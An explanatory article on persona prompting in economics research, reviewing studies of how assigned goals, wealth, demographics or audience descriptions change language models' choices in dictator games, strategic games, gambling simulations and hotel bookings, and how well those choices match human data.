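# Persona prompting and the economic choices and beliefs of language models

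## What is persona prompting, and in what sense can it change a model's preferences?

Persona prompting means instructing a large language model to answer as a particular person or type of agent. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next, and the prompt is the text it receives before it starts to answer. The persona may be a short sentence, such as "You are a libertarian", or a full page of biography. The persona adds to the text the model uses to predict its answer, but it does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its influence ends with the conversation.

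Economists use persona prompts to try out an experiment cheaply before they run it on people, as Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) propose in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Survey researchers use them to generate artificial respondents, as Argyle and colleagues did in 2023. Companies use them to guess how an audience will react to a message. Developers use them to steer a product, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends setting a role for this purpose, even in a single sentence.

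In design and marketing research, "persona prompt" usually means an instruction for a model to write a profile of an imaginary customer rather than to answer as one. Most of the 83 prompts that Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025) collected in *Using AI for User Representation* are of this type.

### The parts of a prompt

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, print a full example. In condensed form it looks like this:

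| Part | Where it stands | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | System message | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Persona instruction | System message | Think like the following person for the next response. |
| Persona text | System message | Kayla, "a beam of Southern charm" with an "occasional competitive streak": a married secretary of 54 from Dallas, Georgia, with a high-school education. |
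| Task | User message | We have $510 to divide. Name the share p that you offer me. If I accept, I get p × $510 and you keep the rest. If I refuse, you keep all of it. |
| Answer format | User message | A written rationale, and a number between 0 and 1 for p. |

Chat models take their input as a series of messages, each labeled with its source. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user message holds the user's turn. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead calls the application builder's message the "developer" message and reserves "system" for OpenAI's own text. Under that spec, the developer's instructions outrank the user's when the two conflict. Research papers mostly use "system message" for whatever the experimenter puts first. For models without a system message, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) puts the persona at the top of the prompt,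 followed by an empty line.

Kayla's task is a version of the dictator game, an experiment in which one player alone decides how to split a sum with another. In the usual form, the second player has no say. Cook and colleagues let the second player refuse, but a refusal gives the dictator the whole pot, so a purely self-interested dictator still offers nothing. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so even a self-interested player may make a generous offer to avoid one. The dictator game removes that motive, so a dictator who gives money away must have another reason, which might be concern for the other player or inequality aversion, the willingness to give up money to avoid an unequal split. A language model might also give because its training data probably includes descriptions of the experiment, or because the recipient in Kayla's prompt is the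 user, whom chat models are trained to please.

Measuring a persona's effect requires comparing the model's answers with and without it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses a typical baseline, in which the system message states only that the model is a player in an economics game and the user message asks how it would divide $100. This baseline still assigns a role of sorts, and it reveals that the situation is an experiment. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline system message that begins "You are a decision maker", and its two persona versions add only the word "generous" or "selfish". If the splits then differ by more than chance, the added word caused the difference. Kayla's description differs from the baseline in dozens of words, so working out which details mattered takes a large number of such personas.

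### From probabilities to answers

A model does not hold one fixed answer to the question of how much to give. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and converts the scores z into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In sampling, the software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. T is the temperature, which the experimenter sets. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and as T rises the probabilities become more even. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, experimenters run it many times and study how the answers vary.

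Suppose a game has two possible answers, "split evenly" and "keep everything", and let p be the probability of the first. The odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log odds are zero. If a persona adds 1.0 to the log odds, the odds become e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and the probability of an even split rises to 2.72 / 3.72, about 73%. If the model had started at 90%, the same addition would have raised the probability to about 96%. The first change is nearly four times as large as the second in percentage points, though the change in log odds is the same. Log odds are therefore useful for comparing a persona's effect on models that start from different probabilities.

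Temperature affects how large a persona's effect appears, because it divides every difference between scores. At temperature 1, which Horton and colleagues use in most of their experiments, a gap of 1.0 between two single-token answers gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 73%. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses 0.6, which raises that probability to 84%. At temperature zero the model always gives the higher-scoring answer, so a persona that moves the log odds from −0.1 to 0.1 flips every answer, while one that moves them from 0.1 to 3 changes none. A reported effect is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature, which papers often omit. In the design literature that Salminen's group surveyed, only 8 of 27 articles gave the values of any such settings.

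### What "preference" means here

Cook and colleagues write that language models "don't actually want anything", but they study the models' preferences using revealed preference, an idea economists developed for people. An observer can see what someone chooses but not what they value. If the choices are consistent enough, the observer can find a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, such that the person chooses as if to maximize it. Since the person only has to choose as if maximizing the function, the idea works equally well for a program.

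A small calculation shows how a choice reveals a value. Suppose a dictator cares about the share she keeps, 1 − p, but dislikes being ahead, with a weight α on the gap between the two shares. For offers up to one half, the value of an offer is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

Giving away one more dollar costs her a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so it is worth it only if α is greater than ½. A dictator who gives nothing therefore reveals an α below ½, and one who splits evenly reveals an α above it. Cook and colleagues fit a model of this kind, which goes back to the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Theirs includes a second weight for being behind and a noise term that makes better splits more likely but not certain. They also check whether a single α can describe a language model's choices across pots of different sizes. It could not if the language model offered half of a small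 pot and a tenth of a large one, but in their data the size of the pot made almost no difference.

In this sense, a persona changes a model's preferences when the weights that best account for its choices differ with and without the persona. This is a claim about behaviour, so it can be true even if the model has no desires and calculates no utilities. Abels and colleagues fit a choice rule that has the same mathematical form as token sampling, with utilities in place of scores, and they note that the rule can fit choices that arise in an entirely different way.

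They also warn against inferring a preference directly from an action. A model that contributes little to a common pot may place little weight on other players' money, or it may fail to look beyond the current round. Their method estimates the weights on outcomes together with separate terms for noise, short planning, discounting of the future, repetition of the last move and random lapses. A persona could change a model's choices through these other terms without changing the weights, and it would then be a stretch to say that the model's preferences had changed.

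All of this concerns preference outputs, meaning choices among outcomes such as splits, gambles and purchases. Personas also change belief outputs: forecasts of inflation, opinions on policy, and judgments of whether a shop acts unfairly when it raises prices after a storm. Belief outputs have to be evaluated differently. A forecast can eventually be checked against events, while an opinion can only be checked against what the people in question believe. A change in one kind of output does not guarantee a change in the other. Abels and colleagues give the example of an "environmentally concerned" persona that expresses concern when asked directly but does not act on it when the environment competes with its own payoff. A change in a model's stated views on fairness is therefore weak evidence of how it will split $100.

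### Four kinds of persona text

Persona texts differ in how much the model must infer. A preference endowment requires the least inference because it states the goal or value outright. Horton and colleagues use one-sentence versions such as "You only care about your own payoff". Given that goal, the model can find the right answer in a simple dictator game by arithmetic.

A resource endowment specifies an agent's material circumstances, such as wealth, poverty or a budget, but not what the agent would do with them. Experimenters often add a goal as well. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of simulated slot machines, gives its rich persona $10,000 and its poor one $50, but it also instructs the rich persona to preserve its wealth and the poor one to take calculated risks. If the poor persona then gambles more, the comparison cannot separate the effect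 of the balance from that of the instruction.

The word "endowment" can be confusing because in economics it ordinarily means the resources a person starts with, while Horton and colleagues "endow" their agents with goals and political views as well as a stake of $50. The term therefore needs a qualifier, since a preference endowment and a resource endowment are different treatments, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

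Demographic personas describe traits such as age, sex, race, education, job or place, with no stated goal. Kayla is an elaborate example. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) uses much shorter ones, such as "You are a Hispanic woman". The model must link the trait to the choice using associations it learned in training, good or bad. The category's borders are blurry. The 162 personas in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* include an "upper-class person", which hints at money, and a person of conservative ideology, which hints at values. Kayla's competitive streak is a hint too. It seems best to classify a persona by what its text states and to treat what the model infers from it as part of the result.

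An audience description tells the model whom it is talking to. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compares "You are a lawyer" with "You are talking to a fireman". The audience form did slightly better than the speaker form, but the test used factual questions, so the result has little bearing on economic choice. The distinction still applies there, though. A developer who adds "The user is a student" to a budgeting assistant's prompt has not asked the model to be a student, but the spending advice may still change.

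### Responsiveness, adherence and fidelity

A persona can "work" in three senses. Responsiveness is how much a model's answers change, in any direction, when the persona changes. Adherence is how closely the answers follow the goal or trait the persona states. Fidelity is how closely the answers match those of the real people the persona describes.

Each needs its own evidence. Comparing the model's answers under different personas is enough to test responsiveness. Testing adherence also requires a persona that implies an answer, or at least a direction. Abels and colleagues meet this condition by starting with numerical weights on money, equality and the environment and describing each profile in ordinary words. They then infer weights from the model's choices and compare them with the original ones. Adherence barely applies to Kayla, because nobody can say what share a 54-year-old secretary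 ought to offer. Testing fidelity requires data from people.

An invented example shows how much responsiveness, adherence and fidelity can differ. A researcher has a model play the $100 dictator game many times, first as "a frugal pensioner" and then as "a generous nurse". The pensioner gives $0 every time and the nurse gives $50 every time. Responsiveness is high because the persona changes the gift by $50. Adherence is also high because the frugal persona gives less than the generous one. The researcher then recruits pensioners who call themselves frugal and nurses who call themselves generous. The pensioners give $22 on average and the nurses $28, with individual gifts in both groups ranging from $0 to $50. Fidelity is therefore poor, since the model exaggerates the $6 difference between the groups and shows none of the variation within them. If the researcher pooled the two groups in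 equal numbers, however, the average gift would be $25 for both the people and the model, and comparing the averages would reveal neither error.

Conversely, a model that gave about $25 under either persona would score near zero on responsiveness, but its group averages would be within a few dollars of the real ones.

Authors do not always distinguish fidelity from adherence. Horton and colleagues, for instance, write at one point that their agents showed "high fidelity" because the agents followed their assigned goals almost perfectly, which is adherence in the sense used here.

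## What happens when a model is told what to care about?

Whether a model follows its persona is easiest to check when the persona states a goal outright, and Horton and colleagues tested the simplest case. Their first draft, from 2023, used GPT-3, which OpenAI has since retired. The 2026 version repeats the work on dozens of later models, but the persona experiments mostly use OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models are also old now, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact percentages.

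### One-sentence goals

In 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published a set of dictator games in which the dictator, Person B, picks one of two fixed allocations. Horton and colleagues gave six of these games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. Each model played without a persona and under three one-sentence goals: to care only about its own payoff, only about the total payoff of both players (economists call this efficiency), or only about fairness between the players. Each model played every game 100 times in each condition, at temperature 1.

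Five of the six games are enough to show how the goals lead to different choices. Each pair of numbers is Person A's payoff followed by the dictator's.

| Game | Left | Right | Selfish goal | Efficient goal | Fair goal | People choosing Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | Left | Right | Left | 52% |
| Barc8 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | Left | Right | Right | 67% |
| Berk15 | 200, 700 | 600, 600 | Left | Right | Right | 27% |
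| Berk23 | 800, 200 | 0, 0 | Left | Left | Right | 100% |
| Berk26 | 0, 800 | 400, 400 | Left | Either | Right | 78% |

Without a persona, the models behaved differently from the human players and from each other. Llama leaned towards selfish choices, while the other three leaned towards choices with the larger total. With a persona, all four models almost always made the choice that the persona's goal required.

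The clearest exception was Berk23, where the gap between the players is smallest when both get nothing. DeepSeek and Llama did not reliably choose that outcome when told to care only about fairness. The experimenters scored this as a failure of adherence because they took "fairness" to mean the smallest possible gap. In ordinary English, though, fairness hardly requires destroying 1,000 units of money so that nobody comes out ahead, so the scoring may explain part of the failure.

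### Is this anything more than obedience?

An obvious objection is that a model that acts selfishly after being told to be selfish is only following instructions. Economists have long made a similar complaint about computer simulations: the researcher programs the agents, watches them follow the program, and learns nothing new.

Horton and colleagues reply that the researcher controls much less here than in an ordinary simulation. The persona supplies a goal, but the underlying model determines how the agent pursues it. They also regard the model's obedience as useful in its own right. An economic theory specifies a goal and some constraints, and a prompt can state both in words. The model can then apply the theory to situations its equations do not cover. For example, Charness and Rabin's formula handles only two players, but the prompt "You only care about the total payoff" needs little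 change for a three-player game.

The objection seems right for the one-step dictator games. The goal usually determines the choice through simple arithmetic, so near-perfect adherence shows that the models could do the sums and would follow the instruction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that prompts encouraging altruism also shift a model's internal activations, but this does little to answer the objection, since obeying an instruction has to change something inside the model. The objection doesn't apply to personas such as Kayla, who has no stated goal to obey.

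The reply is stronger when a goal doesn't determine the choice. Charness and Rabin also ran two-stage games, in which Person A either takes a fixed allocation or lets Person B decide. In one game, A can take 500 for certain or let B choose whether A gets 800 or nothing. A selfish A is told only to want more money, but the right choice depends on what A expects B to do.

### Mixing the types to match people

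No single goal describes a room full of people, so Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of agents that best reproduced the human choices in the six one-step games. They wrote each persona as a list of the shares of its agents that chose Left. GPT-4o's efficient agents chose Left only in Berk23, so their list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The list for people is (0.52, 0.67, 0.27, 1, 0.78, 0.68). The method then finds the weights w for the efficient, fair and selfish personas that solve

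minimize ‖w_E v_E + w_F v_F + w_S v_S − v_people‖²

subject to w_E + w_F + w_S = 1, with no weight below zero.

Because of the two constraints, the weights can be read as shares of a population. For GPT-4o, the shares were 0.37 efficient, 0.10 fair and 0.53 selfish. For the other three models, the fair share was zero and the selfish share was between 0.51 and 0.56.

If every agent obeyed its prompt perfectly, the share choosing Left would depend only on the mix of agent types, which limits what the population can predict. In Barc2, the fair and selfish agents choose Left, so the predicted share is 0.10 + 0.53 = 63%, compared with 52% of people. In Berk23, the efficient and selfish agents choose Left, so the predicted share is 90%, compared with 100% of people. In Barc8, Berk15 and Berk26, only the selfish agents choose Left. Efficient agents could choose either option in Berk26, but GPT-4o's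 never chose Left. The mixture therefore predicts 53% in all three games, while the shares of people choosing Left were 67%, 27% and 78%.

Those human differences make sense because people weigh both how much a gift costs and where it leaves them relative to the other player. In both Barc8 and Berk15, the dictator can give up 100 to bring the other player 400. In Berk15, where this leaves the two equal, 73% of people did it, compared with 33% in Barc8, where it leaves the dictator behind. In Berk26 the gift costs the dictator 400, and 22% made it. A population of single-minded agents can't reproduce this pattern, because none of them weighs the two considerations against each other.

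The mixture still improved predictions in the two-stage games, which had not been used to fit it. For each model, the experimenters drew 100 agents according to the weights and had each agent play every game five times in both roles. The mean squared error against the human choices was 0.094, roughly half the 0.182 for the same models without personas. But the square root of 0.094 is about 0.31, so the typical prediction was still off by some 31 percentage points, which is too much to treat the agents as equivalent to the original players.

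Horton and colleagues say it is too early to conclude that people come in these three types, because nobody knows why a particular prompt improves the fit.

### Personas that describe how to reason

Part of the mixture's success comes from the human data used to set the weights. To find out what the language model adds, one could compare the mixture with a formula based on the same theory that uses no language model. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) makes such a comparison, using GPT-4o and personas that describe a way of thinking rather than a goal.

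The starting point was the 11–20 game, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who ignores the opponent requests 20, someone who expects the opponent to request 20 requests 19, someone who expects 19 requests 18, and so on. Economists call these players level-0, level-1 and level-2 thinkers. Most people in the original experiment requested 17 or 18. GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs without a persona.

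The personas specified different depths of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker". Under the same constraints as before, the fitting procedure put 47% of the weight on that persona and 34% on one that ranged from level 0 to level 5. Manning and Horton measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution equals the observed one and grows as the prediction gets worse. The mixture reduced it from 2.7 to 0.3.

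A good fit to one experiment proves little, however, since a researcher who tries enough prompts will find some that work. Manning and Horton showed this with a mixture of ten personas of the form "You always pick N", which matched the human choices perfectly. Neither the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types nor a set of historical figures, in which Julius Caesar received nearly all the weight, improved the fit much.

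The difference appeared in two variants of the game with altered payoffs, where people chose differently than in the original. The reasoning personas, with their weights unchanged, reduced the divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 in one variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other. All three arbitrary sets did worse than no persona. An instruction to think two steps ahead can produce a different answer when the payoffs change, while an instruction to pick 17 gives the same answer regardless.

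Manning and Horton then built 883,320 new games by varying the range of choices, the bonus and the way the game paid out. Some were cooperative, some were zero-sum, and almost none can have been in the training data. They drew 1,500 of the games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. The personas and weights were months older than the games. In the average game, the persona agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without personas, 1.38 times as much as the game's equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did, a standard formula for players who reason to different depths.

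The cognitive hierarchy model strictly applies much the same theory and predicts people less well, so the language model must be contributing something beyond the instruction. The objection about obedience therefore fails for first attempts at unfamiliar strategic games. The result doesn't show whether personas about fairness or greed would do as well across so many new games.

### Could the models be remembering the experiments?

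The new games make simple recall unlikely, but the older experiments are almost certainly in the training data. Horton and colleagues point out that models without personas often gave different answers from the published human ones, which they would not have done if they were reciting those results. They also tested for recall more directly with a survey question that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1986. In the question, a hardware store that sells snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of respondents called this unfair or very unfair.

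The personas here were six political labels, ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". Such a label names a set of values without spelling them out, so the model has to supply the details. GPT-4 rated the fairness of price rises to $16, $20, $40 and $100 on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair). It gave 100 answers for each combination of label and price, or 2,400 in all.

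Left-wing personas objected to the price rises and right-wing ones mostly did not. Larger rises got lower ratings, but the political label mattered far more. In the fitted regression, raising the shovel's price from $16 to $100 lowers the rating by about half a point, while changing the label from socialist to libertarian raises it by 2.3 points. The labels alone account for 80% of the variation in the answers and the price alone for 4%. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical. Real conservatives presumably disagree with one another more than that, but we can't check this against the 1986 survey because it did not report its respondents' politics.

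To test whether GPT-4 was relying on memory of the snow-shovel question, the experimenters changed the question in three ways. They translated it into ten languages. They had GPT-4 write ten alternatives with a different product, place or event, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday. They also had it write ten "adversarial" versions, meant to make the same personas answer differently. Each test produced about 2,400 more answers. The table gives each label's rating relative to the moderate persona, after adjusting for price.

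| Persona | Original | Translated | Alternative | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist | −1.44 | −0.60 | −1.01 | −1.17 |
| Leftist | −1.38 | −0.54 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| Liberal | −0.73 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Conservative | +0.31 | +0.01 | +0.42 | +0.52 |
| Libertarian | +0.86 | +0.85 | +1.22 | +1.21 |

The English rewordings left the pattern almost intact, and no adversarial version reversed it. Translation changed it more, making liberals slightly more tolerant of price rises than moderates and conservatives indistinguishable from moderates. Horton and colleagues suggest that the labels mean different things outside English. That is plausible because in French or German politics, for instance, a "liberal" is often someone who favors free markets. If so, the model used the word's meaning in each language rather than the meaning the experimenters intended.

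These tests are good evidence that GPT-4 was not reproducing a memorized answer about snow shovels. They are much weaker evidence that it was not relying on a memorized stereotype that libertarians tolerate price rises, because every version kept the political labels and the stereotype would apply to any shop. The adversary was also GPT-4, so it may have failed to find the cases that would have broken the pattern.

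Horton and colleagues accept that the models draw on their training text and argue that this can be a virtue. They compare a game theory student who has memorized the solution to the prisoner's dilemma, and fails when the payoffs change, with one who has memorized the definition of an equilibrium and can apply it to any game. This is a fair defense for adherence, since a model must have learned what a libertarian is before it can answer as one. It is weaker for fidelity, because the training text may describe libertarians inaccurately.

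### Changing ability instead of goals

Horton and colleagues also tried three personas that stated no goal and differed only in mathematical ability: very bad at math, average, or a genius. The task, from the economist Ryan Oprea, involves 100 closed boxes, some holding $50 and the rest empty. The agent names the sure amount it considers as good as the payment from the boxes. In the lottery version, the agent receives the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, it receives the average of all the boxes, so there is no risk. If ten boxes hold $50, the mirror is worth exactly $5, and any other answer is a mistake.

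People tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and they do the opposite with losses. Economists usually explain this as an attitude to risk. Oprea found the same pattern in the mirror version, where attitudes to risk should not matter. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the mathematically correct value in both versions, but they showed the human pattern in both when given the "very bad at math" persona.

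The mirror answers suggest that this persona had made the models worse at valuing things, though someone who saw only the lottery answers might conclude that it had given them new preferences about risk. Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and decision errors together to avoid confusing the two.

### Several goals at once

Most goals worth giving to an agent conflict with other goals. Abels and colleagues built their personas, in October 2026, around such conflicts. The weights behind them belong to the formula

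U = {θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E} / 10

where X is the agent's own money, Y is the partner's and E is an environmental outcome. The material weight θ_m covers money, and the altruism parameter θ_a gives the partner's share of that weight. A positive θ_eq means inequality aversion, and a negative one means a taste for inequality. The sizes of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env add up to 1.

Twenty-three personas each put all their weight on one concern, split it evenly between two, or split it evenly among all three. Those that cared about money also had an altruism level of 0, ½ or 1. A twenty-fourth persona cared about nothing. One persona, for example, puts half its weight on its own money and half on the environment. In its prompt, it cares "strongly" about both and looks for the option that best balances them.

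Three newer open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, then played three games with a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. In the public goods game, a contribution costs the giver money but raises the two players' combined payoff. In the collective-risk game, contributions that fall short of a threshold may trigger a loss. In the common-pool game, both players draw on a stock that can collapse. Each game had 500 scenarios that varied in payoffs, environmental stakes and number of rounds, and the weights were estimated from the models' choices across them.

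The models' choices clearly reflected the broad priorities they were given. Across personas and models, the correlation between intended and inferred weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. Personas told to care only about equality had an average inferred weight of 0.98 on it. For altruism targets of 0 and 1, the inferred values were 0.05 and 0.93.

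Intermediate weights were less distinct. Intended material weights of ⅓ and ½ produced averages of 0.47 and 0.48, and an intended weight of −0.5 on inequality produced an average of −0.27. These averages pool personas that differ in other respects, so individual profiles may be easier to tell apart than the figures imply. There are still good reasons to expect trouble with intermediate weights.

The prompt causes part of the difficulty. Words such as "strongly" and "balance" don't specify an exchange rate between a token and a unit of environmental benefit, so a model could interpret the same text as a rate of ⅓ or ½ and still be following it.

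Intermediate weights are also hard to infer from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent cares only about its own money and the environment, and each token it contributes costs it 0.4 tokens net and brings one unit of environmental benefit. Contributing is worthwhile if θ_env is greater than 0.4 × θ_m. Since the two weights add up to 1, that holds for any material weight below about 0.71. An agent with a material weight of ⅓ therefore contributes all ten of its tokens, and so does an agent with ½. Their choices would differ only if each token brought between 0.2 and 0.4 units of benefit. Abels and colleagues varied the stakes to create such scenarios, but agents with extreme weights can be identified in far more of the scenarios.

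Even extreme personas behaved differently across tasks. The one told to care only about the environment had an inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The same models also answered fifteen sets of one-off choices between allocations, adapted mostly from experiments on people. Personas that cared only about money, both their own and their partner's, had a material weight of 0.98 in the games but 0.63 in the one-off choices.

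When personas miss their targets, they tend to miss in the direction of the models' default behaviour. Without a persona, all three models gave the environment almost no weight in the common-pool game, where the environmental persona fell furthest short. In the one-off choices, the models gave it a lot of weight by default, and even personas meant to have no concern for it gave it an average weight of 0.21. This pattern would make sense if personas only partly override a model's default. The evidence is only suggestive, because each persona and each game was worded in only one way.

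Estimation error does not fully explain the gaps between intended and inferred weights. When Abels and colleagues fixed the weights at their intended values and re-estimated only the decision errors, the formula predicted choices in new scenarios less well than when they estimated the weights too. The gaps also partly carried over between games. For most weights, the estimate from one game tracked the estimate from another about as closely as the intended weight did, and sometimes more closely. A developer who wants to know how an agent will trade off its goals may therefore learn as much from watching it play one game as from reading its instructions.

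## Does making a persona rich or poor change how it gambles and spends?

Telling a model that its persona has $50 leaves open whether it should guard the money or gamble with it, and economic theory helps only a little. The theory usually predicts that richer people will tolerate larger dollar losses, but also that anyone who dislikes risk will refuse a bet that does not make money on average, whatever their wealth. If a model gambles more as a poor person than as a rich one, the reason is probably the rest of the prompt or the associations with poverty in its training text.

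### Three players at a slot machine

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines as a rich, a middle-income and a poor person. The rich persona was also instructed to preserve its wealth, the middle-income one to grow it steadily and the poor one to take calculated risks. Winning bets paid double. One machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%. A third started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The model did not know these odds. In each round it could bet or stop, and sessions lasted at most 50 rounds. Each persona played 50 sessions on each machine, at temperature 1.

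| Persona | Starting balance | Rounds per session | Average bet | Bet as share of balance | Total bets per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | 1.1 | $100 | 1% | $11 |
| Middle | $500 | 7.8 | $26 | 5% | $176 |
| Poor | $50 | 37.4 | $7 | 13% | $252 |

The last three columns are calculated from the study's averages and counts and exclude rounds without a bet. The rich persona averaged only 1.1 rounds per session, and a decision to stop counts as a round. It refused the first bet in 134 of its 150 sessions and left after one bet in the other 16. Only 5 of the poor persona's 5,609 rounds had no bet, so it almost never chose to leave. At least half of its sessions ran to the 50-round limit, and the shorter ones presumably ended when the money ran out.

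Every middle and poor session was longer than every rich one. The model also rated the risk of the game from 0 to 100, and the poor persona's average rating was 4.15 standard deviations above the rich one's. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, but in human experiments the standard deviation reflects differences among people, while here it reflects differences among repeated runs of the same few prompts. The persona therefore mattered far more than sampling noise, but this does not show that wealth affects GPT-4.1 more than it affects people.

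The study also doesn't isolate the effect of wealth, since the instructions differed too. Swapping the instructions, so that a rich persona was told to take calculated risks and a poor one to preserve its wealth, would have separated the two effects. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) has a design that would also help. Only some of its prompts have the model pursue a goal, and its investment task offers three risky options that all lose 10% on average and differ only in how widely the results vary. A shift among these options therefore reflects a taste for variance rather than a hope of profit.

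The slot-machine paper explains its results with prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's proposal that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, avoiding risk when ahead and seeking it when behind. The poor persona would then gamble because it is behind. But the reference point is usually what a person has now, so a player with $50 who has not yet bet is no further behind than one with $10,000. The poor persona is behind only if the model compares it with a better-off life that the prompt never mentions. The paper concedes that the model may instead be completing a stereotype of rich and poor people, and that these explanations are hard to distinguish with its data.

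The poor persona also seemed to learn little from playing. Its risk rating settled at about 65 within five rounds, and the rank correlation between the rating and the round number was only 0.03. That is weak evidence by itself, since a player has no reason to keep changing the rating when the odds are constant. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence. They averaged 60 out of 100 on the even machine and 54 on the one that paid out 35% of the time. On the second machine, the model said it was uncertain in 93% of rounds, and its bets lost about $2 a round on average. Over 50 rounds, the even machine should produce about 25 wins and the worse one 17 or 18, a gap of roughly twice the normal chance variation. A player could learn little from ten rounds, but after 50 the poor persona's fairness ratings for the two machines should have differed more than they did.

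### Do poorer people gamble more?

Human evidence partly supports the poor persona's behaviour. *Subjective Relative Income and Lottery Ticket Purchases*, by Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein, led some low-income participants to think of their income as low, and these participants were more likely to buy lottery tickets. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Why People Buy Lottery Tickets*, those who felt poorer bought nearly twice as many tickets as those who felt better off, although state lotteries return only 53 cents on the dollar. This is the closest human parallel to the slot-machine study because the experiment changed participants' sense of how poor they were, but not their actual income.

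*The Winners and the Losers*, a study of gambling taxes in Finland, reports that people on lower incomes spend a larger share of their income on gambling, especially on lotteries and gaming machines, but people on higher incomes spend more in total. The poor persona's bets were large relative to its balance, which fits the finding about income share, but the rich persona refused almost all gambling, which doesn't fit the higher total spending of richer people. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since gambling can make people poor, as the Norwegian registry study *Income and gambling disorder* points out.

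Other research suggests that poverty makes people more cautious. Haushofer and Fehr (2014), in *On the psychology of poverty*, concluded that poverty causes stress, which may lead to short-sighted and risk-averse decisions. But in a working paper with a co-author, Haushofer calls the evidence on how scarcity and stress affect economic preferences "relatively weak". Human research therefore hasn't settled how a poor persona should play, but GPT-4.1 played as though poverty had a well-established and very strong effect.

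### Booking a hotel room for someone else

A slot machine mostly shows whether a player will bet, while choices between goods can also show an agent's willingness to pay, meaning how much money it will give up for a particular feature. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* by having models choose between hotel rooms. The rooms differed in view, floor, minibar, club access, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The 480 possible rooms made 240 pairs, and the model picked one room from each.

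The researchers then fitted a logit model, which gives each feature a coefficient b for how much it changes the log odds of choosing a room. Suppose a feature adds b_k to the log odds and each extra dollar of price changes them by b_price, a negative number. The price rise that exactly cancels the feature's appeal is

willingness to pay = −b_k / b_price

The published coefficients for GPT-4o's choices are 3.72 for club access and −3.12 for price, both per standard deviation. Half the rooms have club access, so its standard deviation is 0.5, and the standard deviation of price is about HK$565.7. Club access therefore adds 3.72 / 0.5 = 7.44 to the log odds, and each dollar subtracts 3.12 / 565.7 = 0.005515. Dividing 7.44 by 0.005515 gives a value for club access of about HK$1,349. Hotel guests valued it at HK$437 in the human study from which the researchers took the room features.

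Reusens and colleagues repeated the choices with two descriptions of the user added. In one, the user is on a business trip, and the company is paying for everything and wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. In the other, the user is a student who wants to travel around the world "as budget-friendly as possible". The table gives the willingness to pay for club access in Hong Kong dollars. The human figures in the second and third columns are for leisure and business travellers, respectively.

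| | No description | Student | Business traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | No estimate | 92,562 |
| Human guests | 437 | 411 | 513 |

The descriptions moved the models' choices in the expected directions, but by much more than the two groups of guests differed. Gemini always booked the cheapest room for the student, so its choices don't show how it valued the other features. Llama and GPT-4o did the same in more than 95% of pairs. Their student estimates are shaky because they rest on the few remaining choices, and some of the negative values are not statistically significant. The comparison with human guests is also loose, because few leisure guests are students on a world tour and not all business guests have unlimited expense accounts.

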